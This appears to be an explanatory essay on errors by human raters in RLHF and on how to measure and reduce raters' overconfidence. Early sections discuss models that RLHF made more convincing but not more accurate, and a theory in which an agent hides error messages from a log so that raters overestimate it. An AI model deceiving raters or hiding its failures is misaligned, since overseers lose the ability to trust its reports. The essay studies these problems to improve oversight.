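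The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

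Under these conditions, the model could do little better than guess and then defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the Arena-based reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Accuracy was around 50% before and after training, the same as guessing between two options.

They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of after. In the one setting they reran, RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of only making it more persuasive.

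Their rerun doesn't show exactly what went wrong in the original. When they kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. This is hard to reconcile with the rerun, where changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove the pattern. They couldn't afford the further runs needed to separate the effects of the two changes.

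They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would accept more or fewer wrong answers from the corrected model. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong. They didn't rerun the other question-answering setting or the training for the programming task, either. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in the programming task.

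The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They added that they had never instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone, and that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, especially where computing power is limited.

This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, although a rater with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The reply is less convincing for the model in training, because that model answers the questions, and hiding most of a passage from it doesn't imitate a hurried rater.

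The dispute casts little doubt on the measurements of human raters, who did accept more wrong answers from these particular models after RLHF. It is much less clear how often ordinary RLHF would produce such models, though Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Their rerun fits the worked example fairly well, because training improved accuracy once the reward could depend on whether an answer was correct. But the reward model in the original experiment lacked the passage, whereas a rater with an illusion sees the whole answer and misjudges it.

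### Correcting for what raters believed

A developer who knew what raters had misunderstood might be able to correct for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this mathematically for raters who see only part of what an AI did. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the agent either never attempted it or failed and hid the error.

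Lang and colleagues assume that the rater averages over everything that might have happened, giving more weight to what she thinks is more likely:

apparent value = Σ (probability she assigns to an event) × (value of that event)

Suppose leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −3, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −4. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she values the log at −0.4. She prefers it to a visible error at −3, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors, even though a hidden error is the worst outcome. If she thought the chance was 90%, she would value the silent log at −3.6, and training would no longer reward hiding errors.

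Ordinary RLHF therefore trains a model to do what looks best to raters. Lang and colleagues proved that if this differs from what is best, and the same events always produce the same log, the resulting model must show what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the model makes raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value so that raters underestimate it less, for example by filling the log with details they didn't want.

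In the proof, apparent value minus true value equals the amount by which raters overestimate the model minus the amount by which they underestimate it. This difference grows when the model goes from the truly best behavior to the best-looking one, so either overestimation rises or underestimation falls. This holds whether or not the AI intends to mislead anyone.

A correct model of the rater's beliefs can help the developer treat a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched it on video sometimes thought it had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for staying there. A developer who knew what the viewers believed could instead treat their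 approval as approval of grasping.

Lang and colleagues tested a training method that takes the rater's exact beliefs into account, using a simulated rater in four small cases where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behavior. The method found it in three of them, though they attributed one success to luck. In the fourth, different sets of values would have led the rater to make exactly the same choices, so even perfect knowledge of her beliefs couldn't reveal which values were hers.

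The vaccine rater has a different problem, because she can read both answers in full. Lang and Forré extend the mathematics to her case. They describe an answer by its features and allow the features a rater believes it has to differ from those it really has. In their example, a person rates pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one that works.

Suppose a rater gives working code 2 points and subtracts 10 points for a vulnerability. She misses the vulnerability in one piece of working code and rates it 2. A developer who knows she missed it will conclude that this rating isn't evidence of how much she minds vulnerabilities. If she notices the vulnerability in a similar piece of code, she rates that one −8, and the developer can work out the 10-point penalty, so her mistake about the first piece does no harm.

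However, the developer has to know that the rater missed the vulnerability in the first piece of code. If they assume she saw it, their model of her beliefs is wrong about what she failed to understand. With no other example, they will calculate that the vulnerability didn't matter to her, since she gave vulnerable working code the same 2 points as safe working code.

The illusion of explanatory depth makes this error likely. A rater who doesn't notice the gap in her understanding will report that she understood the code, and a developer who believes her will build the wrong model. The mathematics can represent a confident, mistaken belief, but the rater can't tell the developer that she has one.

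Lang and colleagues also proved that small errors in a developer's model of a rater's beliefs lead to only small errors in the values the developer infers, if the correct model would have identified those values. This is reassuring when the developer thinks a rater is 80% sure of something and she is really 75% sure, but it offers little protection when the developer thinks she noticed a vulnerability that she had no idea was there.

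Lang and Forré suggest that developers could use large AI models to help represent both what is true of an answer and what a rater believes about it. This might avoid relying on the rater's own account, but the proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it on people. It would work only if the AI model could recognize that antibodies don't store the body's memory of a germ and also predict that someone reading answer B will believe they do.

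## How to measure the illusion in raters

Before developers could correct for misunderstandings that raters don't know they have, someone would have to measure the illusion in raters. Psychologists usually measure it by having people rate how well they understand something, explain it, and then rate their understanding again. No published study seems to have run this full procedure on people labeling preferences.

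Each of the closest experiments lacks something needed to measure the illusion in raters. Wu had people compare AI answers and justify their choices, but didn't ask how well they understood the answers. Chromik and colleagues ran almost the whole procedure, but on people studying a loan model. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) appears to describe the student experiment from *Overconfidence without Understanding*. It measures the illusion as the gap between students' predictions and their later ratings of their explanations. But the predictions and ratings measure different things, so a student who thinks they understand zippers but explained them badly would count as having an illusion.

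### A test in six steps

A test on raters could combine these parts, and it should begin by training raters on the 7-point scale with examples that fit the task. In the loan experiment, a 1 meant being able to name the facts the model used, and a 7 meant understanding how much each fact mattered and how the facts interacted. For the vaccine pair, a 1 might mean that raters can name antibodies and memory cells, a 4 that they can list the main steps, and a 7 that they can explain why each step leads to the next and what would happen if one failed. Raters would then be less likely to give a 6 just because they could follow the text.

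The researcher picks one answer in each pair as the target, and the rater does the following:

1. She reads both answers and rates how well she understands the process that the target answer describes.
2. She chooses the better answer and states how likely the target answer is to be correct, from 0% to 100%.
3. She explains, in 50 to 100 words, how each step in the target answer leads to the next.
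4. She answers a diagnostic question.
5. She rates her understanding again, in response to the same question as before.
6. She chooses again and states a new probability.

The diagnostic question is necessary because some raters will explain a wrong answer without getting stuck. A rater could write that antibodies learn the germ's shape and stay in the blood, ready for next time. That is a fair account of the wrong answer, B, and has no obvious gap. So the question should have a different answer depending on whether B is right. One such question is whether a person with hardly any antibodies against a germ left in their blood, years after vaccination, could still respond to it faster than the first time. The correct answer is yes, because of the memory cells, but a rater who believes B should say no.

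A second question could ask what B implies about this person. A careful reader who knows no biology would answer the second question correctly but not the first, whereas someone who misread B might get both wrong.

*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated their understanding of a topic before and after discussing it with an AI model, but took a comprehension test only afterward, so that the test couldn't teach them anything before the discussion. A diagnostic question about antibodies could also make a rater more cautious, so it comes after her first choice. By then, however, she may have learned something by writing the explanation. To check for this, the researcher could have a few extra raters answer the question without explaining anything.

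Raters shouldn't see their test results until after step 6, because a rater who learns her score no longer has to notice for herself that she overrated her understanding. In the loan experiment, seeing test results lowered online participants' ratings more than explaining did. The researcher could reveal the results afterward and ask for one more rating. If ratings fell only then, raters would have overrated their understanding, but explaining wouldn't have been enough to make them notice.

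### Planting errors

Researchers can count wrong choices only if they already know which answers are wrong. One way to ensure this is to have a specialist change a single causal step in a correct answer, keeping the length and tone the same. Other specialists should then confirm, separately and without a time limit, that the new version is wrong. Wen and colleagues used similar standards to determine which answers were correct. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question, and each program had to pass an average of 34 tests.

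The more polished answer should be the correct one in half of the pairs that contain an error. Otherwise a rater who distrusted all polished writing would get every pair right without understanding them. Some pairs should contain two correct answers, so that raters don't learn to expect an error in every pair.

Raters may still become suspicious after finding a few planted errors. These errors may also be easier to find than those of a model that has learned, through RLHF, which mistakes raters miss. Either problem would make raters look more careful in the test than they are at work.

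### Comparison groups

Ratings may fall from step 1 to step 5 for reasons other than explaining, so the researcher should randomly assign raters to four groups that differ only in step 3.

| Group | Task in step 3 | What a comparison with this group can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain this answer | Explain the target answer | (the group of interest) |
| Explain another answer | Explain an AI answer about something unrelated, such as tides | Explaining anything makes people doubt themselves |
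| Copy | Copy out the target answer | Close rereading is enough |
| Rate twice | Do a puzzle for the same length of time | Ratings and choices change anyway when someone asks again |

Each rater should be in only one group, because doubt about one answer can spread to others.

Copying lowered people's ratings in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, so this experiment needs a copying group too. Copying out B also makes a rater read its last sentence, which contains the plainest error and which she might otherwise skip. If copying corrected as many choices as explaining did, a developer might only need to get raters to finish reading.

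The group that rates twice matters most for the second choice, because people often change their minds for no obvious reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Without a comparison group, a researcher might attribute such changes of mind to the explanation task. Raters who choose again after ten minutes would remember their first choice and probably change it less often.

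Besides comparing average drops, the researcher needs to know whether the raters who overrated themselves most also lowered their ratings most. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, this was true only for items people had explained. However, the first rating is used to calculate both the overrating and the drop, so a rater whose first rating is too high by chance will seem to have overrated herself and will also tend to show a larger drop. Because all four groups answer the diagnostic question, the researcher can use it to estimate how much of this relationship appears even when nobody explains anything.

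### Calculating the measures

In this invented example, eight raters in the first group each judged a different answer, and four of the answers contained a planted error. Judges who don't know the raters' own ratings use the same 7-point scale to score the understanding each rater demonstrated in the explanation and on the diagnostic question. The probability c comes from step 2, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

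| Rater | y | First felt rating | Demonstrated | Second felt rating | c | (c − y)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
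| Average | 0.5 | 4.75 | 3.50 | 4.125 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The most direct measure of the illusion is felt minus demonstrated understanding:

4.75 − 3.50 = 1.25 points

This treats a judge's 4 as equal to a rater's 4, which is why both need training on the same examples.

The rating drop is the first felt rating minus the second:

4.75 − 4.125 = 0.625 points

In this example, explaining and answering the diagnostic question removed half of the overestimate. Rater 2 overrated herself by 3 points but didn't lower her rating, so the drop in ratings doesn't show her overestimate.

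The researcher can calculate the false positive rate separately for raters who report high understanding. If high means 5 or more, and accepting means giving a probability above 50%, then raters 1, 2 and 3 reported high understanding of a wrong answer and two of them accepted it:

2 / 3 = 67%

The rate for all four wrong answers is 50%. If the difference held up in a large sample, it would be a problem for any developer who gives more weight to raters who say they understand. The comparison is fair only if the groups judge the same wrong answers, since some errors are much harder to see than others.

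The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from the truth:

Brier score = mean of (c − y)² = 2.00 / 8 = 0.25

A perfect score is 0, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would also score 0.25. So these raters did no better than that by this measure, even though six of the eight were on the right side of 50%. Raters 1 and 2 account for almost three quarters of the total, because squaring adds a large penalty for confident mistakes.

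### Calibration is not enough

The same eight raters are perfectly calibrated on average. Each probability implies a level of confidence in the rater's own verdict, since a rater who thinks an answer is 20% likely to be correct is 80% confident that it's wrong. That confidence averages 75%, and 75% of the verdicts are right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* illustrates good calibration with nearly the same case, someone who believes they got 75% of the items right and did.

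But the raters with a right verdict were 72% confident on average, and the two with a wrong verdict were 85% confident. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls the first number minus the second "discrimination". It should be positive, but here it is −13 points. Giving extra weight to confident labels would make this data worse.

A stricter check of calibration would catch the problem by comparing confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, but it would need far more than eight judgments. Conversely, a rater who is 55% confident whenever she is right and 51% confident whenever she is wrong can tell her right verdicts from her wrong ones, but she is badly underconfident if most of her verdicts are right.

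A drop in ratings after explaining may only mean that everyone has become more modest, which can improve average calibration without helping anyone identify which of their labels are wrong. Discrimination between right and wrong labels is more useful to a developer who has to decide which labels to trust.

Discrimination is harder to measure. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures of how well people's confidence separates their right decisions from their wrong ones. All were valid in that they fell when Rahnev deliberately made some confidence ratings less informative. But many depended strongly on how well people did at the task, so a researcher who gave one group easier answers to judge could mistake that group's higher accuracy for better self-knowledge. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that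 a person's score on one occasion did not predict their score on another well.

The number of judgments made a large difference. When Rahnev altered 2% of the confidence ratings, the measures fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations if calculated from 50 judgments and by 1.04 if calculated from 400. People made hundreds or thousands of decisions in these two-choice tasks. A rater who must read two long answers and explain one will complete perhaps a dozen judgments in a session, so the test could compare groups of raters but probably couldn't rank individuals.

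### Paying for honest confidence

These calculations assume that raters report what they really believe. A proper scoring rule is a way of paying people under which they expect to earn most by doing so. The Brier score can serve as one. If a rater believes an answer is correct with probability p but states c, her expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, and the first term is smallest when c equals p. Suppose she earns $5 minus $5 times her squared error, and she is 70% sure. On average she earns $3.95 if she says 70% and $3.50 if she says 100%.

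Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged raters from answering 50%, and they state that their payments were not a proper scoring rule. In the programming task, a verdict at full confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 if she claimed to be certain, $3 if she claimed 75%, and $2 if she admitted she was guessing. Claiming certainty every time would have maximized a rater's average pay. Many raters chose 75% instead, but the payments may still have raised the confidence they reported.

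Proper scoring has limits too. The rater who is 70% sure loses only five cents on average by saying 80%, which is too little to care much about. Some people will also move their answers toward 50% to avoid a bad result. And the rule encourages raters to report what they believe, but it doesn't make those beliefs accurate. A rater with an illusion would honestly report that she was 95% sure of B, which is what the researcher needs to know for this test.

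### How many raters the test needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough for 80% power, which means that if the effect is as large as they assume, four out of five such experiments would detect it. For comparing two groups of equal size, a good approximation is

raters per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. For the d of 0.49 from the 2002 studies, the formula gives about 65. The calculation in *Understanding, fast and shallow* gives 64. For a d of 0.3, the formula gives about 175.

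It is safer to assume the smaller effect, because the 0.49 is the whole drop from before explaining to after, including any part that would have happened anyway. If ratings fell by 0.7 points among raters who explained and 0.3 among raters who copied, the net effect would be 0.4 points, or a d of just under 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Four groups of 175 would total 700 raters.

The researcher may need fewer raters. The formula assumes that drops vary as much from person to person as the ratings themselves do, which is true if first and second ratings correlate at 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, about 70 raters per group would be enough to detect the same 0.4 points. A small pilot study would give a rough estimate of the correlation.

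Changes in what raters accept would be harder to detect. If each rater judges one wrong answer and explaining cuts the false positive rate from 50% to 40%, detecting the change would take about 385 raters per group. Having each rater judge several wrong answers would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because a rater who misses one error is likely to miss others.

A test on raters would also need dozens of answer pairs from several subject areas. If all 700 raters judged only the vaccine pair, the result would be precise but might apply only to that pair. For this reason, *Understanding, fast and shallow* treats its topics as a random sample from a larger set. It also checks its sample size by simulation.

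Measuring the illusion is not especially expensive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports paying participants $14 an hour. At that rate, 700 half-hour sessions would cost $4,900, before platform fees and the specialists' time. Recruiting biologists or programmers as raters would cost much more.

### Cheaper checks during normal work

A company can build small checks into raters' ordinary work, since it can't ask them to explain every label in writing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items can be informative, though they leave open how much checking is needed to improve the data.

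Showing a rater the same pair again a few days later can reveal labels that are close to guesses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better, which is not far above a coin flip. The researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. This check would miss a rater who finds the same answer convincing every time she reads it. Dropping the slight preferences could make matters worse if raters who overrate their understanding tend to express strong ones.

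Showing raters the same pair twice, with the order swapped, detects those who choose by position to save effort. But it does not detect raters who sincerely prefer one item for its clarity, because that item is just as clear in either position.

Rewording the answers may be more useful. A developer could move the training camp comparison to answer A, with memory cells as the veterans, and state B's claims plainly. If a rater who preferred B now prefers A, the comparison probably influenced her choice more than the biology did. She may like vivid writing, which is a legitimate preference, so a single reversal wouldn't prove that she had misjudged her understanding. Someone also has to reword the answers without changing their meaning.

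Mouse movements could show whether raters reach the end of each response. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part, which would encourage raters to finish reading. But a rater could answer those questions correctly and still believe a response that is wrong.

Comparing raters' stated confidence with known answers is the only one of these checks that directly tests whether they are confident and wrong. The developer mixes in some answers with verified verdicts, asks raters for a probability each time, and calculates the false positive rate and Brier score as above. The results apply only to the kinds of question for which verdicts exist. Those questions will often be about simple facts, so a rater could do well on them and still be overconfident about mechanisms. Raters may also learn to recognize the test items.

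Small samples are a problem here too. A rater who is right 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 items with known answers. Pooling raters gives a steadier estimate for a whole subject, such as immunology, but doesn't identify which raters are overconfident.

Checking the trained reward model for problems can't easily replace verifying answers. Wu found that statistical tests could detect when as few as 10% of labels were reversed, but the tests required either training several models or a set of labels already known to be clean.

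## Changing the rating task to reduce the illusion

If a developer finds the illusion in its raters, changing the rating task would usually be cheaper than hiring different people. Several of the designs below are already used with people who judge AI answers, including written reasons, an option to skip, and specialist raters. However, nobody seems to have tested whether any of them reduces an illusion of explanatory depth in raters. The closest controlled experiments tested how to word the question and what to tell raters about the model, but participants compared clips of driving rather than written answers.

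### Explaining before choosing

The most direct design is to have a rater explain how the process described in an answer works before she chooses the better answer. This might expose a gap in her understanding that she hasn't noticed. She should explain first because, once she has chosen, she may write to defend her choice. She should explain the mechanism rather than give reasons for her choice, since Wu's participants could give reasons even for answers they had rejected.

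Most existing projects ask raters for reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters justify each preference, then trained a model to write similar justifications before naming the better answer. The model scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, while a model trained to name only the better answer scored 90.0%. Training on the justifications therefore didn't help the model, but the comparison didn't test whether writing them improved the raters' choices.

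In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters judge whether AI answers leak sensitive information. They must explain their choice before they see an AI model's comparison of the answers, so they can't copy it. An AI auditor then looks for explanations that are vacuous or contradict the rater's own labels. This check would catch "Good response. I like it", but probably not a clear, consistent explanation that is wrong, such as one that says antibodies remember germs.

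Some evidence from outside AI suggests that written reasons help. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to support their ratings of how relevant web pages were to a search. They found that, over 10,000 judgments, this made the ratings more reliable and took experienced workers almost no extra time. But explaining immunity in 50 to 100 words would take longer than saying why a page is relevant, and reliable ratings can still be wrong.

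The closest experiment with AI explanations comes from Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates in Europe to one of four chatbots:

- An ordinary chatbot gave complete answers.
- A "future-self" chatbot asked users to explain its answer back in their own words, then gave feedback.
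- A contrasting chatbot offered counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives.
- A guiding chatbot gave hints and held back the solution.

Everyone used their chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered a question that a researcher graded. These are the results for the concept, with percentages that put the bottom of each scale at 0% and the top at 100%:

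| Chatbot | Felt understanding | Graded understanding | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.65 out of 5 (91%) | 1.90 out of 3 (63%) | 28 points |
| Future-self | 4.32 out of 5 (83%) | 2.36 out of 3 (79%) | 4 points |

A self-rating of 91% doesn't mean the same as a grade of 91%, so the size of each gap means little. The difference between the gaps is more interesting, and about two thirds of it comes from higher grades rather than lower self-ratings. But the higher grades could be due to chance (p = 0.073), and grades for the concept did not differ significantly across the four groups. Eleftheriou and colleagues don't clearly report a separate test of felt understanding. The statistics they list for it are nearly identical to those for grades.

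On the puzzle, users of the ordinary chatbot scored 1.40 out of 4. The group with guided hints scored significantly higher, by 1.14 standard deviations, but the improvements in the other two groups were not significant. The four groups did not differ significantly in workload, trust or how they rated their experience with the chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries that the other three offered, so the style of interaction may not explain all of the improvement. The effect on learning time is also unclear. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that the future-self group learned the concept faster than the ordinary group, but the statistic in their table has the same sign as the increases in grades, which would normally mean that the future-self group was slower.

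Guided hints would be hard to use with raters, who have to see a complete answer before they can judge it. Explaining back is easier to adopt, but these students got feedback on their explanations. Without feedback, a rater could explain B fluently and feel reassured. Contrasting cases might suit raters better, because they already have two answers to compare. A developer could ask, "A and B disagree about what stores the body's memory of a germ. Which is right?" Many raters would then realize that they didn't know. But the students answered only about a third of the contrasting questions, so the question would have to be compulsory.

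### A warm-up on another topic

Having raters explain every answer is expensive. It would be cheaper to have them explain something unrelated, such as how a zipper works, at the start of each session. This should make them less sure of their knowledge in general, although Meyers and colleagues found an effect about half as large in people who only copied out a description of a room.

Meyers and colleagues also summarize an earlier experiment of theirs that is more directly relevant to choices. People who had tried and failed to explain an economic issue changed their opinions more after learning what professional economists thought than after learning that members of the public thought the same. This also happened when people had explained something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off.

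A rater who has just failed to explain how a helicopter works might therefore pay more attention to a WHO page about memory cells. But she might also defer more to the AI model if she thinks of it as the expert. Wilson found that the effect of one session had partly worn off after a week, so raters would probably need to repeat the exercise. They might soon start doing it without much thought.

### Whether doubt improves choices

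The main objection to both designs is that a rater can feel less sure and still make the same choice. If she was 95% sure of B and is now 75% sure, she still picks B, and the developer receives the same label. Crawford and Ruscio saw the same pattern with political positions.

Lowering raters' confidence could even make the labels worse. Suppose 100 people judge the vaccine pair. Sixty correctly choose A but are only 65% sure, because they vaguely remember something about memory cells. The other 40 find B convincing and are 95% sure. If a warm-up moves everyone halfway toward 50%, the first group falls to 57.5% and the second to 72.5%. Nobody changes their answer, but if people skip any pair on which they are less than 60% sure, only the 40 wrong labels remain.

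These numbers are invented, and real raters might react differently, but the example shows why it matters whose confidence falls. In Meyers's thesis, explaining the item itself was the only task that lowered ratings most among people who had overrated themselves, so having raters explain the answer may be worth the extra effort.

Iwatani, Honda and colleagues, in *Reducing the illusion of explanatory depth*, report that people with a stronger illusion were more likely to make a biased decision. Telling them about their illusion and giving them accurate information reduced the bias. This is the best evidence that decisions can improve, but it doesn't show whether doubting their understanding helped, because the information might have been enough by itself.

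A researcher could test whether explaining an answer helps raters only when they can also check it. Half of the raters would explain an answer, and half of each group could search the web before choosing. If explaining helped only the raters who could search, this would suggest that doubt is useful because it makes people check. In that case, a developer should combine the explanation task with something a doubtful rater can do, such as look up a claim or pass the pair of answers to someone else.

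### Asking about steps, parts and claims

A smaller change, which takes almost no extra work, is to replace "How well do you understand this answer?" with "How well could you explain why each step leads to the next?" The new question targets the confusion Zemla and Corral studied between what something does and how it works. In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's experiment, more specific wording lowered people's first ratings.

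Wording can also affect preference labels, though not reliably. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips from a driving game. The car loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. It might collect more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other. The researchers wanted people to judge the clips by a particular rule, such as total points.

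Training people in a rule made their choices follow it closely, while changing only the question worked for some rules but not others. In a follow-up experiment, people trained in one of the rules no longer followed it when they had to apply their training to a different kind of task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training had tired them. Participants could also see what happened in each clip, whereas a rater may not know what antibodies do, however well a developer words the question.

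Splitting an answer into claims gives the rater something to check. B includes these three:

- Antibodies can recognize a germ by its shape.
- Antibodies store the body's memory of the germ.
- The antibodies from the vaccine are still circulating years later.

The first claim is true, the second is false, and the third is true of some antibodies but not of many others. The second claim is easier to question without the training camp analogy, and a rater could settle it with a quick search.

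Some rating tasks already split judgments, though less finely. *PrivacyAlign* has separate checkboxes for leaking sensitive information and for leaving out relevant information. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), crowdworkers compared an answer with a source document, judged its completeness and correctness separately, and listed any missing sentences. Raters of the vaccine pair would have to find a source themselves.

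A rater who checks a list of claims can miss errors in how the answer connects them. "Vaccines produce antibodies" and "protection can last for years" are both true, but it doesn't follow that the antibodies provide all of the lasting protection. So the list should also include the links between claims. If a rater writes the list and doesn't realize that B depends on where the memory is stored, they may leave that claim out.

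The crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment earned about $15 an hour. At that rate, spending two minutes on each of five claims per answer would cost $5 per pair of answers, which is within Lambert's estimate for human labels but toward the expensive end for a large data set.

### Skipping, taking longer and asking an expert

An "I cannot judge this" option lets a rater who knows she can't evaluate an answer avoid guessing. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues let raters skip a task or say that neither answer was valid. Otherwise, raters had to pick a winner, which was meant to discourage noncommittal ratings and encourage them to look closely at small differences. This makes sense if a closer look would help, but a rater who doesn't know how memory cells work can't tell whether an answer about them is correct by rereading it. *PrivacyAlign* lets raters mark a pair as unsure and flag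 it for review.

Raters with the illusion would seldom use an option to skip a pair, but they might after trying to explain the mechanism. An honest rater also loses money by skipping if the company pays only for completed labels. But if the company pays the same for skipped pairs, some raters will skip whatever takes longest to read.

More time would help raters who skim or have no chance to look things up, but it is less useful to those who don't know what to look for. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, raters who had 20 minutes to research each question did no better than if they had always agreed with the model. At $15 an hour, 20 minutes costs $5 and three minutes costs 75 cents. A developer would probably get more from the extra time by giving raters a specific claim to check.

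Passing hard items to experts should help most when the rater lacks knowledge that a specialist has. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. They could search the internet but not use AI models. Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark, about 10 points above the previous best. But the data set was also more than four times as large as HelpSteer2-Preference and covered more kinds of task. Nobody had generalists label the same items for comparison, so we can't tell how much the specialists contributed.

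Deciding which items to send is harder. If raters choose, they will keep the ones they wrongly think they understand. Questionnaires about raters may not help much either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little about which raters were inconsistent, although they didn't study overconfidence.

A developer could instead send specialists every item on certain subjects, or any item whose rater fails a diagnostic question. Specialists cost more. They can also overrate their understanding of their own field, so having a second specialist check some of their labels would be worthwhile.

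### Telling raters how capable the model is

A rater may also accept B because she thinks the model is usually right. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beliefs about a model's abilities change people's preferences. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car drives well enough to stay on it.

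The participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, the car drove legally in both videos, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive safely, while another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then wrote about which skills the car should learn. A third group saw no video beforehand.

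People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues removed many people who failed attention checks, which left 46 in each group. They also analyzed only the choices people said they were extremely confident about, so we don't know how the videos affected less confident choices.

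They suggest that developers tell raters about a model's known limitations, but they tested a video followed by a question, not written instructions. For the vaccine pair, a developer might start the session with a few of the model's well-written but wrong answers. This would take little effort and could counter the tendency to overestimate AI models. But an AI wrote both A and B, so the examples would give raters reason to doubt both, and would help only if raters then checked the answers.

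The examples should also be representative, because showing raters only the model's worst mistakes could make them too suspicious. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters with different beliefs about how often an AI agent would make random moves. In three of the four settings, training went best when the belief was exactly right.

### Using confidence in training

Raters could also state how confident they are in each label and be paid according to a proper scoring rule, but this can reveal only what they believe about themselves.

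Some research on paying raters addresses a different problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how to assess and motivate people who label preferences. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models raters as either labeling at random or fully committed, and assumes that committed raters' labels follow the ideal preferences. This model is useful for thinking about effort, but it excludes committed raters who are confidently wrong about B.

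To use confidence in training, a developer can give each label a weight and minimize

loss = −Σ w_i log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here i identifies a label and w_i is its weight. If every weight is 1, this is the usual training method. A label with a weight of 2 counts as much as two identical labels with a weight of 1. One simple way to turn a confidence c into a weight is

w = 2c − 1

so that a pure guess (50%) counts for nothing and a certain label (100%) counts fully. If several people label the same pair, and the reward model fits that pair exactly, the difference between the two scores will be

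gap = ln(total weight for A / total weight for B)

Consider again the 60 people who correctly choose A with 65% confidence and the 40 who wrongly choose B with 95% confidence.

| How the developer weights the labels | Total for A | Total for B | Learned gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| By stated confidence | 60 × 0.3 = 18 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | −0.69 |
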